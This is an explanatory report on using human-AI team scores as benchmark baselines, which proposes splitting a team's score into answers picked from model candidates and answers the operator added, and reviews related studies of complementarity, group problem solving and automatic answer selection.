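# Human-AI teams as a benchmark baseline: telling picked answers from added reasoning

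## What a human-AI team score on a benchmark is

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. A score is hard to interpret on its own, so many studies also report a baseline, usually the score that people get on the same material. In older studies, those people worked without AI. Some researchers now let them use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, and report a human-AI team score, which is the score that person and model reach together.

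*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a job that businesses give to applied scientists. The model must interview a business user, work out what the user needs, and build a software agent that does it. The seven tasks range from screening supplier invoices to serving bank customers. Another language model plays the business user and gives details only when the builder asks for them. The benchmark then tests the finished agent on cases that the builder never saw.

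For their human baseline, Srivastava and colleagues had two people attempt each task, with a soft limit of four hours and access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared the results with the average of three successful builds that Opus 4.8 made by itself in AppSci-Agent, their own harness (the software through which a model runs commands and calls tools). The better of the two human attempts beat that average on six of the seven tasks, and the mean of the two beat it on four.

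The people may not account for the whole difference in score, because the two sides used the same model in different harnesses. Srivastava and colleagues also ran Opus 4.8 inside Claude Code without a person, but they report those runs on a stricter measure, which takes the worst of three builds on each test case and averages the results. Since a worst score cannot exceed an average one, the stricter figure is a lower bound on the average used in the human comparison. They tried two sets of instructions, and the last column below gives the higher of the two lower bounds.

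| Task | Two human attempts, with Claude Code | Opus 4.8 alone in AppSci-Agent, average | Opus 4.8 alone in Claude Code, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice screening | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Customer-call records | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Contract compliance | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Slide decks | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Airline bookings | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Customer-database questions | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
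| Bank support | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

On contract compliance, both people beat AppSci-Agent, but they averaged about 0.54, while Claude Code with no human averaged at least 0.60. Much of the apparent human lead on that task may therefore come from a difference between harnesses. Claude Code alone also did better than either person on the customer-database questions. Invoice screening is more promising for the humans, who scored 0.99, but Claude Code's score is known only to be at least 0.81, so it is unclear how close it came. Each task also had only two attempts, which is very few.

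The interviews give better evidence of a human contribution. People drew out 83% of the requirements that the simulated user was holding back, against 59% for Opus 4.8. When the researchers gave Opus 4.8 the full specification instead of an interview, its score on the stricter measure rose by 6.8 points in one setting and 19.8 in the other, though they ran no significance test. Asking good questions probably helped, but it didn't guarantee a high score. On contract compliance, both people extracted every requirement, and one of them still scored 0.43.

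### What an operator can do

In this report, an item is one benchmark question or task with a known correct answer or scoring rule. An operator is a person who answers items with the help of one or more language models. A candidate is an answer to an item that a model has produced and the operator can see. In AppSci-Bench, building the invoice screener is an item, and each version of the screener that Claude Code writes is a candidate. On a multiple-choice exam, a candidate might be a single letter with a paragraph of explanation.

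Faced with an item and a model, an operator can:

- choose a candidate and submit it as it stands;
- check a candidate, by running it, looking up a source or asking a second model;
- re-prompt, which means asking again, in other words or with a complaint about the last answer;
- supply facts the model lacked, such as what the business user said in the interview;
- edit a candidate;
- solve the item alone and ignore the model.

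Most sessions mix several of these activities. Choosing is only picking, and checking mostly helps the operator pick. An operator who solves the item alone, or whose edit turns a wrong candidate into a right one, has added an answer. Re-prompting and supplying facts are harder to classify, because the model writes the final answer but would not have written it without the operator.

The team score counts a correct item as one success whether the operator recognised a correct answer that the model had already produced or supplied reasoning that no model answer contained. To split the score into picked and added answers, a researcher has to know which model answers the operator saw and whether any of them was correct.

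### Four uses of the score

Whether the missing split matters depends on what the score is for. Researchers put team scores to at least four uses.

One use of a team score is to show that items are solvable at all. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) consists of coding tasks meant to defeat models working alone. It includes a task template only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its instances and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. Tasks that pass this filter might be broken, but the team result shows that at least some can be solved. With GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, 45 students and recent graduates passed 31.11% of their tasks, compared with 18.89% without it. Copilot alone, running Claude Sonnet 4, passed 0.67%. A correct solution proves that an item is solvable whether the person or the model thought of it, so this use does not require telling picked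 answers from added reasoning.

Another use of a team score is as a target for models, as in AppSci-Bench. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, has an earlier baseline of the same kind. Eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers, and they could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The best of the three attempts became the "expert" score. OpenAI's model o1 scored higher at first, but the people overtook it after 24 hours.

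Other researchers keep AI out of their human baselines. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR timed professionals on software tasks, recorded their screens, and threw out attempts that used disallowed AI tools. Excluding AI is getting harder. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that most software engineers now depend on language models and would work more slowly without them than engineers did before such models existed. It cites a METR survey from February 2026 in which 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Team baselines will probably become more common for this reason alone.

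Whether a human-AI baseline needs to separate picked answers from added ones depends on the claim it supports. A company that wants to know if an agent outperforms engineers with their usual tools needs only the total score. The separation matters if the claim is that people still have some ability that models lack. If the operators mostly picked well among the model's own candidates, software that picks equally well could close the gap with no new reasoning from the model, but it could not if they mostly added answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, has developers describe the resources their human participants could use. From that description, a reader can learn that a baseline is a team baseline, but not whether the people mostly picked answers or added them.

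The third use is to measure how much a model helps people, which the literature calls uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices hard questions and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with only the internet got about 5% right after statistical adjustment. Those who also had several leading language models got over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16. Someone worried about misuse needs only the total score, because the danger is the same whether the novice reasoned or copied the models' answers.

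The distinction between picking answers and adding reasoning matters when explaining why the novices did not do better. Models alone often outscored them, as on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, where the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. The novices may have failed to get the right answer from the models, or they may have seen it and not chosen it, and the total score is not enough to determine which. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model 0.211. It is hard to attribute that lead to added reasoning because a few participants found the questions posted online, and the researchers cut that part of the study short.

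Language models may also help people answer written questions without helping them do practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, access to language models did not improve the main outcome, though few people in either group completed the sequence of tasks. Participants who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

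The split matters most for the fourth use, estimating what human oversight of AI can catch. An overseer is valuable where the model is wrong, and agreeing with the model on those items is the failure to worry about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) took the items on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the 37.7% that the model reached alone. The gain came mostly from people agreeing with the model when it was right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was correct, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a change that was not statistically significant.

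### The case for testing people and models together

Some researchers want team scores to be a central part of how the field measures AI. They often call a human-AI team a centaur, a word from chess, where human players once teamed up with programs. According to *cyborg evals*, these teams beat the best chess programs from 2005 to 2007, had a disputed advantage over the next decade, and had none from 2017 on.

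*AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) gives three arguments for what it calls centaur evaluations. First, benchmarks direct research, so researchers who test models without people will build models that replace people. Second, qualities such as helpfulness and interpretability concern a user, so a test that includes one can measure them directly. Third, joint tasks can be harder and more realistic than exam questions, on which leading models tend to reach the top score.

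Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, extend the first argument and add an empirical point. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that a model tuned for the highest accuracy on its own can make a worse partner, because people struggle to predict when it will fail. They would keep solo benchmarks for cheap screening and save tests with real participants for systems close to deployment. They also address the objections that human studies are slow and expensive and that people vary. They think shared infrastructure and sound experimental design solve much of this, but concede that operators' skill at working with AI is an important confounder that the field has to learn to measure.

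CentaurEval comes closest to showing that a human-AI team can add reasoning rather than just pick answers. Models alone scored near zero partly because Luo and colleagues selected tasks that models fail. The gain from 18.89% for people alone to 31.11% for people with the assistant is a fairer test of the partnership, and it was statistically significant. It is less clear how the people and the assistant worked together. About half the participants (51%) reported adopting a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed, as did 12 of the 15 best performers. Luo and colleagues call this co-reasoning, but it could equally be people choosing well among strategies instead of finished answers. The assistant also used over four times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) with a person steering it as it did alone, 2.20 million per task against 0.50 million, so some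 of the team's advantage over the model alone may come from extra computation.

In *AI should not be an imitation game*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab project page, Haupt and Brynjolfsson require a centaur evaluation to specify the human, the interface and the scoring. They write the team's performance with model *i* as *Y* = *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*), where *K* is the budget of tokens or computing power and *L* is minutes of human time. Setting *L* to zero gives the model alone, and setting *K* to zero gives the person alone. The slope ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*L* is the gain from one more minute of human time. This improves on a bare team score because researchers must report both solo baselines and both budgets. But the slope doesn't show how the person helped, because a minute spent recognising a correct candidate can raise *Y* as much as a minute spent working out an answer that the model had missed.

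A team score goes up whenever the model's candidates get better, even if the operator only accepts them, so a leaderboard of team scores could end up rewarding the solo ability that proponents of centaur evaluation wanted to draw attention away from. The pilot study that Kulveit and colleagues sketch would partly detect this. Participants would fix real software issues in one of four conditions (human alone, AI alone, and the two together either in real time or taking turns), and the researchers would log how often people accept or override the AI's suggestions and how often they are right to. But a record of overrides would not show whether the operator replaced a suggestion with another of the model's candidates or with their own work.

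## Splitting a team's score into picked and added answers

An item is covered if at least one of the candidates that the operator saw is correct, and uncovered if all of them are wrong. Three quantities then describe the team:

- coverage, the share of items that are covered;
- pick rate, the share of covered items that the team gets right;
- addition rate, the share of uncovered items that the team still gets right.

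Suppose there are *N* items, of which *C* are covered, and the team gets *K* of the covered items and *M* of the uncovered ones right. Every item is either covered or uncovered, so the team's total is *K* + *M*. Dividing by *N* and splitting each term gives

(*K* + *M*)/*N* = (*C*/*N*) × (*K*/*C*) + ((*N* − *C*)/*N*) × (*M*/(*N* − *C*)),

or in words:

**team score = coverage × pick rate + (1 − coverage) × addition rate.**

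This split is arithmetic, so it holds for any team on any benchmark that marks items right or wrong. The oracle picker, an imaginary chooser that always picks a correct candidate when there is one, is a useful reference point. Its pick rate is 100% and its addition rate is zero, so its score equals coverage.

### Two teams with the same score

Take an invented benchmark of 200 items. The model's first answer is right on 100 of them. The operator sees that answer and three more, and at least one of the four candidates is right on 140 items, so coverage is 70%. The team gets 132 items right, a score of 66%. It could have got there in either of these ways:

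| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Covered items right, of 140 | 124 | 104 |
| Uncovered items right, of 60 | 8 | 28 |
| Pick rate | 88.6% | 74.3% |
| Addition rate | 13.3% | 46.7% |
| Team score | 66% | 66% |

The operators in case A pick well but rarely add anything. Always taking the first candidate would give the right answer on 100 of the 140 covered items, and the operators in case B pick hardly better than that. But they solve almost half of the items on which the model failed four times. Each team beats the model's first answer by 32 items. Picking accounts for 24 of those in case A and 4 in case B.

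Software that picked answers as well as the operators did and added nothing of its own would score 62% in case A but only 52% in case B, when the model's first answer already scores 50%.

A better model would also help case A's team more than case B's. If coverage rose to 170 items and both rates stayed the same, each newly covered item would raise the expected total by the pick rate minus the addition rate, which is 0.75 in case A and 0.28 in case B. Case A's team would then get about 155 items right and case B's about 140. In practice the rates would probably change too, since the items still uncovered are likely to be the hardest.

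Publishing coverage next to the team score is of limited help. A team that scores above coverage must have added some answers. For example, 150 right answers with 140 covered items would mean at least 10 additions. But a score of 132 is below 140, so the number of additions could be anything from 0 to 60. To find the number, researchers have to compare the team's answers with the candidates item by item, which they can do only after the fact. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note the same limit for complementarity, the usual term for a team doing better than either of its members alone.

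### One answer from each side

Many studies of complementarity have two answers per item, one from the model and one from people. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) set out the algebra for this case in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They define the opportunity, Ω, as the share of items on which only the human answer is right, and the risk, *R*, as the share on which only the model's answer is right.

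How much could a perfect chooser gain from having both answers? Let *B* be the share of items on which both are right. Then:

- the model alone scores *B* + *R*;
- the human alone scores *B* + Ω;
- an oracle that takes whichever answer is right scores *B* + Ω + *R*.

The better of the two sources scores *B* + max(Ω, *R*). Subtracting that from the oracle's score leaves Ω + *R* − max(Ω, *R*), which is min(Ω, *R*). So choosing between two sources can add at most the share of items that only the weaker source gets right. In Shi and colleagues' data, where Ω was 12.7% and *R* was 15.5%, the highest score possible by choosing was 12.7 points above the model's.

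A real chooser gains less, because some of its switches are mistakes. Its gain over the model is the share of items on which it rightly switches to the human answer, minus the share on which it wrongly switches. For someone who always takes the human answer, the gain is Ω minus *R*.

The two accuracies don't determine Ω, because it also depends on whether the person and the model fail on the same items. Shi and colleagues measure this with the excess joint error, the share of items on which both are wrong minus the share one would expect if their errors were independent. If *E* is that excess, then

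Ω = Pr(human right) × Pr(model wrong) − *E*.

If a person and a model are each right on 60% of items and their errors are independent, Ω is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, and the oracle reaches 84%. If they instead fail on exactly the same items, Ω is zero and the oracle stays at 60%. If they never fail together, the oracle reaches 100%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about forecasting. It also reports that current models do not naturally make errors that complement people's, and that prompts designed to change this had little effect.

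This two-source oracle differs from the oracle picker, which can choose only from the model's candidates. If the model's one answer is the only candidate, then Ω is the share of items that are uncovered but that the person can solve alone, which equals (1 − coverage) times the person's unaided success rate on uncovered items. Everything the two-source oracle gains over the model is therefore an added answer, even though the oracle only chooses between answers.

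### Items that neither side solves alone

Ω and *R* leave out the items on which both answers are wrong, where a team may still find the right one. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) include them in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. They define the complementarity potential as the errors of whichever member is better overall. The inherent part is the errors that the other member's own answer would have corrected. The collaborative part is the remaining errors, where neither answer was right. In their example of a cancer diagnosis, the radiologist says malignant and the AI says no cancer. If they share what they based their answers on, they may together reach the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour.

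Hemmer and colleagues illustrate the scheme with 25 invented items. The AI errs on 13, the human on 15, and both on 5. The AI is the better member, so the potential is 13. The human could correct 8 of the AI's errors, which equals min(Ω, *R*), and the other 5 are the collaborative part of the potential. They then suppose the team makes 9 errors, 4 fewer than the AI alone. The team corrects 3 of the AI's errors by using the human's answers and solves 3 items that neither could solve alone, but it gets 2 wrong that the AI had right. They divide the improvement into an inherent effect of 3 and a collaborative effect of 1, which is 3 gained minus 2 lost.

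With the AI's answer as the only candidate, coverage in this example is 12 of 25. The team keeps 10 of the 12 covered items, a pick rate of 83%, and gets 6 of the 13 uncovered ones, an addition rate of 46%. These two rates seem clearer than a collaborative effect of 1, which doesn't show the 3 new answers or the 2 spoiled ones.

The split between "inherent" and "collaborative" gains doesn't match the split between picked and added answers, because inherent gains can be either. When the AI is the better member, they are correct human answers that no candidate contained, so they count as additions. They are picks when the human is better, because they are then correct AI answers that the human adopted.

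Hemmer and colleagues also ran two experiments in which participants answered each item, saw an AI's answer, and then gave a final one. None of the AIs was a language model. In the first experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses from a short table of facts, and some also saw photographs that the AI did not have. The teams' average error was $160,095 without the photographs and $148,009 with them, compared with $163,080 for the AI alone. In the second, 144 people classified 15 distorted images with help from one of two AIs. Both AIs were wrong on 26.7% of the images, but the researchers had trained one to do well on images that people find hard. Teams with that AI were wrong on 14.6%, and teams with the ordinary one on 24.7%.

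In every condition the inherent effect was positive and the collaborative effect was negative. With the specially trained AI, people's own correct answers cut the error rate by 22.0 points, and the collaborative effect raised it by 9.9 points. Teams had little room to find correct answers that neither member had alone, because the person and the AI were both wrong on only 1.9% of items. Almost all the answers people added were ones they had reached before seeing the AI's. The collaboration mostly determined how many of those answers people kept and how many of the AI's correct answers they rejected.

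### What psychologists learned from groups

Psychologists had a similar problem comparing groups with individuals. In 1932 Shaw gave three transport puzzles to five groups of four students and to 21 students working alone. The groups solved far more of them, and Shaw credited the discussion within the group. Lorge and Solomon showed in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (1955) that much of the advantage could have arisen without any useful discussion.

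In their simpler model, a group solves a puzzle if any one of its members could have. If a person succeeds with probability *P*, then all *k* members fail with probability (1 − *P*)^*k*, so the group succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *P*)^*k*.

On a puzzle about ferrying jealous husbands and their wives across a river, 3 of the 21 individuals succeeded. The formula predicts that 46% of groups of four would succeed, and 3 of the 5 groups did. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, it predicts 33%, and 2 of the 5 groups succeeded. Neither gap was statistically significant, though with only five groups, a gap would have had to be very large to reach significance. But the formula failed on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which 3 groups solved even though no individual had.

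The formula also gives the coverage expected if the answers were independent. If one answer is right half the time, four would cover 94% of the items. The four candidates in the invented benchmark cover only 70%, as expected of a model that tends to repeat its mistakes.

Lorge and Solomon's work led to a standard control called the nominal group. Fiore and Schooler (2001) explain in *Convergent or Divergent Problem Space Search* that a researcher forms one by pooling the answers of people who worked separately, then compares it with a real group of the same size. Without that control, a group can look good just because it has more people. In *Neural Correlates of Group Versus Individual Problem Solving Revealed by fMRI*, for instance, participants got 73.7% of problems right in groups and 56.3% alone, but the researchers declined to treat the difference as evidence that groups are superior.

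Real groups often score lower than nominal ones. Fiore and Schooler gave people sets of words such as "strike, same, tennis" and asked for the word that links them ("match"). Nominal groups got 53% right and real groups got 43%. Their scores on anagrams did not differ significantly. Talking apparently made the real groups miss some answers that a member would have found alone, though the study had only six groups of each kind.

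The result also depends on how the researcher chooses among the pooled answers. *Whether two heads are better than one is the wrong question* (Hautz, Hautz and Kämmer, 2020) describes an experiment in which medical students diagnosed simulated patients. Individuals were right 50% of the time, real pairs 67.8%, and nominal pairs, which took the more confident student's answer, 56.7%. The real pairs may have worked out diagnoses that neither student had, or they may only have been better than the confidence rule at spotting which student was right. Better picking could be enough to explain their score. If two students are each right half the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right 75% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since students tend to get the same hard cases wrong, but it could still be above 67.8%.

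For a human-AI team, the matching nominal group consists of the model's candidates and the operator's pre-advice answer, which the operator records before seeing any model output. If the team beats an oracle that always picks the best answer from this set, it has produced answers that neither side had at the start. Beating only a simple selection rule doesn't show this, because the team may just have chosen well.

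Hautz and colleagues doubt that such comparisons explain much. They think it is nearly impossible to credit an interacting team's result to any one member, and they point out that real and nominal groups differ in too many ways. The problem is a little easier with a language model, because a researcher can generate and save its candidates before the operator starts, so the operator can't affect them.

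### Where the split gives credit to the wrong side

If an operator solves an item unaided and then selects the matching candidate, the item counts toward the pick rate because it is covered and the team got it right. This holds even though the model contributed nothing to the answer.

Data from medicine suggest that this is common. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final one. Each of the three answers is right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. The table has the counts for two of the studies, one on knee scans and one on video clips of growths in the colon. In the last column, the AI's diagnosis counts as the only candidate.

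| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Knee scans | Colon clips | How the split counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 | uncovered, missed |
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 | added |
| wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 | covered, missed |
| wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 | picked |
| right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 | uncovered, missed |
| right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 | added |
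| right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 | covered, missed |
| right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 | picked |

In the colon study, 7,291 final answers count as picked. The clinicians had already given the right diagnosis in 6,464 of those cases, or 89%, before they saw the AI's answer. In the other 827, they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. In the knee study, they had already been right in 95% of the picked answers.

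These two studies are also a real counterpart to cases A and B. The final scores were close, at 77% for the knee scans and 80% for the colon clips, but the parts were very different. Coverage was 80% on the knee scans and 73% on the colon clips, the pick rate was 80% compared with 95%, and the addition rate was 66% compared with 42%.

The knee team had a higher addition rate than the colon team but scored below the 80% that its AI got alone. Its radiologists mostly kept their first answers, which helped them avoid most of the AI's errors, but they also rejected the AI's correct answer in 238 of the 284 cases where they had started out wrong. With one candidate per item, a team beats the model only if it adds more answers than it loses from the covered items. The knee team added 203 and lost 249, while the colon team added 1,199 and lost 424.

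The 245 colon cases in which both first answers were wrong and the final one was right may not be clear evidence of added reasoning. Campagner and colleagues model every diagnosis as a choice between two options, so when both sides are wrong, they agree, and the clinician only has to reverse the answer to be right. Clinicians also abandoned an answer on which both sides were right 173 times, so some of the 245 may be changes of mind that happened to be correct. Multiple-choice benchmarks have a milder form of this problem, because an operator who rejects every candidate answer has fewer options left to guess from.

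Hints cause the opposite error. Suppose an operator notices that the model has misread a date, tells it so, and gets a correct answer back. If the researcher counts everything on the screen as a candidate, the item is covered and the answer counts as picked. In case B, if all 28 additions had come from such hints, coverage would be 168 items instead of 140, the pick rate would be 79%, and the addition rate would be zero. Measuring coverage on frozen candidates restores the 28 additions, but it may give the operator too much credit, since the model might have found some of those answers on a fifth attempt without a hint.

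Lorge and Solomon's second model allows group members to solve a puzzle jointly by dividing it into stages. A member who can manage only the first stage and one who can manage only the second will solve it together. Under this model, if 15% of people could do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither, then 61% of groups of four would succeed, close to the 60% that Shaw observed for the husbands and wives. Lorge and Solomon chose some of those percentages to fit, so this shows only that pooling could explain the result. A programmer who repairs one line of an AI model's otherwise correct code has pooled stages in the same way. Because no candidate was correct, the split counts the whole solution as added, including the lines the AI model wrote.

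## The model's own answers and its own ability to choose among them

A language model often gives different answers to the same question because it generates text partly at random. An operator who asks four times is more likely to see a correct answer than one who asks once, so part of a team's lead over the model's first answer comes from the extra attempts. To isolate the operator's contribution, researchers have to compare the team with a model that gets as many attempts as the operator saw and uses software to choose among them.

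In the invented benchmark, the team scored 66% and the model's first answer scored 50%. If a majority vote over the same four candidates scored 60%, the operators would have added 6 points instead of 16. This comparison isn't possible with AppSci-Bench, because its human builders could ask Claude Code to rewrite an agent repeatedly, while the solo score estimates what Opus 4.8 achieves in one attempt.

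### Estimating coverage from repeated attempts

Researchers call the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct pass@*k*. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) uses it, averaged over items, as its measure of coverage. Generating exactly *k* answers per item gives a noisy estimate. It is better to generate a larger number, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and ask what share of all possible sets of *k* answers would include at least one of them. There are C(*n*, *k*) such sets, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only wrong answers, so

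pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

Suppose a model answers an item 10 times and is right 3 times. The 10 answers form C(10, 4) = 210 sets of four, of which C(7, 4) = 35 contain only wrong answers. The estimated chance that at least one of four attempts is right is therefore 1 − 35/210, or 83%. Putting the model's 30% success rate into Lorge and Solomon's formula gives 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. That estimate is too low on average, because it amounts to drawing the four answers with replacement, so the same wrong answer can come up twice.

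Coverage means little on multiple-choice questions. Four different candidates cover any four-option question, whatever the model knows. Even random guessing covers 68% of such questions with four guesses and 99% with 16. Once every item is covered, the addition rate is undefined, and the oracle picker's score is 100% however little the model knows. Researchers who want to split a team's score should keep *k* small on such items or remove the options.

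### Automatic pickers

An automatic picker must pick a correct candidate without the answer key. The simplest is a majority vote, which submits the most common final answer. It needs no extra model calls, but it fails whenever one wrong answer is more common than the right one. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and gives no usable answer 10% of the time. If the other 60% is all one wrong answer, a vote over 16 attempts is right only 7.4% of the time. If that 60% is spread evenly over 32 wrong answers, the vote is right 88.7% of the time, although coverage is the same in both cases.

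When a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, voting over more attempts doesn't correct it. Li and Li also reanalysed answers that Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, gave to competition mathematics problems. Going from 16 attempts to 1,024 raised coverage from 80.0% to 95.2%, but the vote's accuracy stayed near 60%.

Agreement between different models is stronger evidence in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), answers that all four models from different families agreed on were right 99.5% of the time on the mathematics problems in MATH-500, but only 76.9% of the time on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

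Other pickers use the content of each candidate. Developers train a reward model to score answers. A verifier, which can be a trained model or an ordinary program, checks whether an answer is correct. Researchers can also use a language model as a judge by showing it the candidates and asking it to choose.

Three studies each compared such pickers on the same candidates. *GRACE* (2026) had models answer questions about tables of data. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) used questions about cause and effect, with eight candidates each. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five low-cost models write three programs for each of 100 programming tasks. Each pick rate below is the picker's score divided by coverage.

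| Study | Coverage | Picker | Score | Pick rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GRACE* | 77.6% | Random choice | 62.9% | 81% |
| | | Majority vote | 63.1% | 81% |
| | | Model as judge | 66.9% | 86% |
| *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* | 51.8% | Model as judge | 27.4% | 53% |
| | | Reward model | 30.5% | 59% |
| | | Symbolic checker | about 42% | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues | 91.4% | Model as judge | 75.2% | 82% |
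| | | Public examples | 90.6% | 99% |

A high pick rate can be misleading. The judge in *GRACE* took a correct candidate 86% of the time when there was one, but most of the candidates were correct anyway, so a random choice managed 81%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* has a more informative measure, which it calls conversion efficiency:

(picker's score − majority vote's score)/(coverage − majority vote's score).

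For the *GRACE* judge this is 3.8/14.5, or 26%, so the judge missed about three quarters of what a perfect picker could have gained over the vote. The same calculation works for people, with the model's first answer in place of the vote. The operators in case A gained 24 of the 40 items that better picking could have added, or 60%, and those in case B gained 4, or 10%.

The programming result shows how easy picking becomes when a program can check the answer. Each task came with a few public examples of inputs and correct outputs, and submitting the program that passed the most examples recovered 453 of the 457 covered items. The model judges, which could run the same examples, recovered 376. Much of that loss came from judges returning no choice rather than a wrong one. When Yang and colleagues submitted the first available program in those cases, the total rose to 437. On mathematics problems,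 where there was nothing to run, judges with the same fallback got 186 of 292 right and a three-way vote got 182, a difference that could be due to chance.

Tests that a model writes for itself are less reliable. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found that even the best possible use of such tests left accuracy between 5.4 and 18.6 points below coverage, because correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on them. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, 57% of tasks had no correct candidate after 500 attempts. Picking among the candidates can't solve those tasks, so an operator's own reasoning would be easiest to see on them.

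*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) warns that a larger pool of candidates gives a reward model more chances to find an answer that scores well but is worse. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers may therefore overstate how well it picks from a large pool.

The strongest language models are now very good at picking the right answer to questions that have a single correct one. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) gave models 16 candidate answers per question. Anthropic's Opus chose correctly 94.6% of the time with thinking, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 91.2% of the time with reasoning and about 74% without it. A much smaller judge reached 87.2% when it could compare the candidates with one answer from GPT-5.6. Without that answer, it was significantly less accurate than either large model. Picking well may therefore be largely a matter of solving the question and finding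 the candidate that matches, as it can be for a human operator.

### Testing a model as a picker

A model that scores well alone may be good at producing answers, at choosing among them, or both. To measure its choosing separately, researchers can freeze a set of candidates and give the same set to every picker. Only items with both right and wrong candidates are useful for this. Yang and colleagues had 98 such programming items. Using the public examples to choose led to a correct program on 94 of them, compared with 78 for the judges with the safeguard. People can take the same test, so their pick rates can be compared with a model's.

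Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested three leading models on 1,080 tasks, such as choosing an apartment or scheduling a meeting. In each task, the model had to decide whether to act at once, ask a question, or propose relaxing a constraint that made the request impossible. The models first wrote their own answers, then, in a separate run on the same tasks, chose among four options, only one of which was fully correct. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, by what was uncertain or varied in the task.

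| What varied | GPT-6 Astra, writing → choosing | Gemini 3.1 Pro, writing → choosing | Claude Sonnet 5, writing → choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 99.7 → 98.9 | 98.9 → 98.9 | 91.1 → 76.9 |
| Objectives | 93.6 → 93.9 | 90.6 → 91.4 | 82.2 → 73.6 |
| Constraints | 90.8 → 100 | 97.2 → 100 | 98.3 → 99.7 |
| All tasks | 94.7 → 97.6 | 95.6 → 96.8 | 90.6 → 83.4 |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when choosing among options than when answering on their own, and nearly all of their gain came from the constraint tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse when choosing, even though every set of options contained a correct answer. It corrected 29 wrong decisions but replaced 106 right ones with wrong ones, mostly because it more often chose to ask a question when it could have acted. A good human picker could therefore improve on a team baseline built on Claude Sonnet 5 by more than the model's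 solo score suggests, at least on tasks like these.

The experiment is a limited measure of how well models choose among their own answers, because Li and colleagues wrote the options, including plausible wrong ones. A model's own mistakes might be easier for it to detect than these wrong options, or harder, since it may well rate its own wrong answers as correct.

A model that sees candidates can also ignore them and solve the problem again. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) tested this by having a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer problems from two mathematics competitions either after reading four candidates or from scratch.

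| Correct candidates among the four | After reading them | Fresh attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When no candidate was correct, the model still answered 15.5% of the problems correctly, which this report defines as its addition rate. A fresh attempt did better, so reading the wrong candidates hurt on average, and the 15.5% is not good evidence that the model combined useful steps from failed solutions. The result is only narrowly statistically significant and comes from one small model, but it suggests a control for human-AI teams. If operators solve 20% of the items with no correct candidate, researchers should check how many of those the model would have solved with one more attempt.

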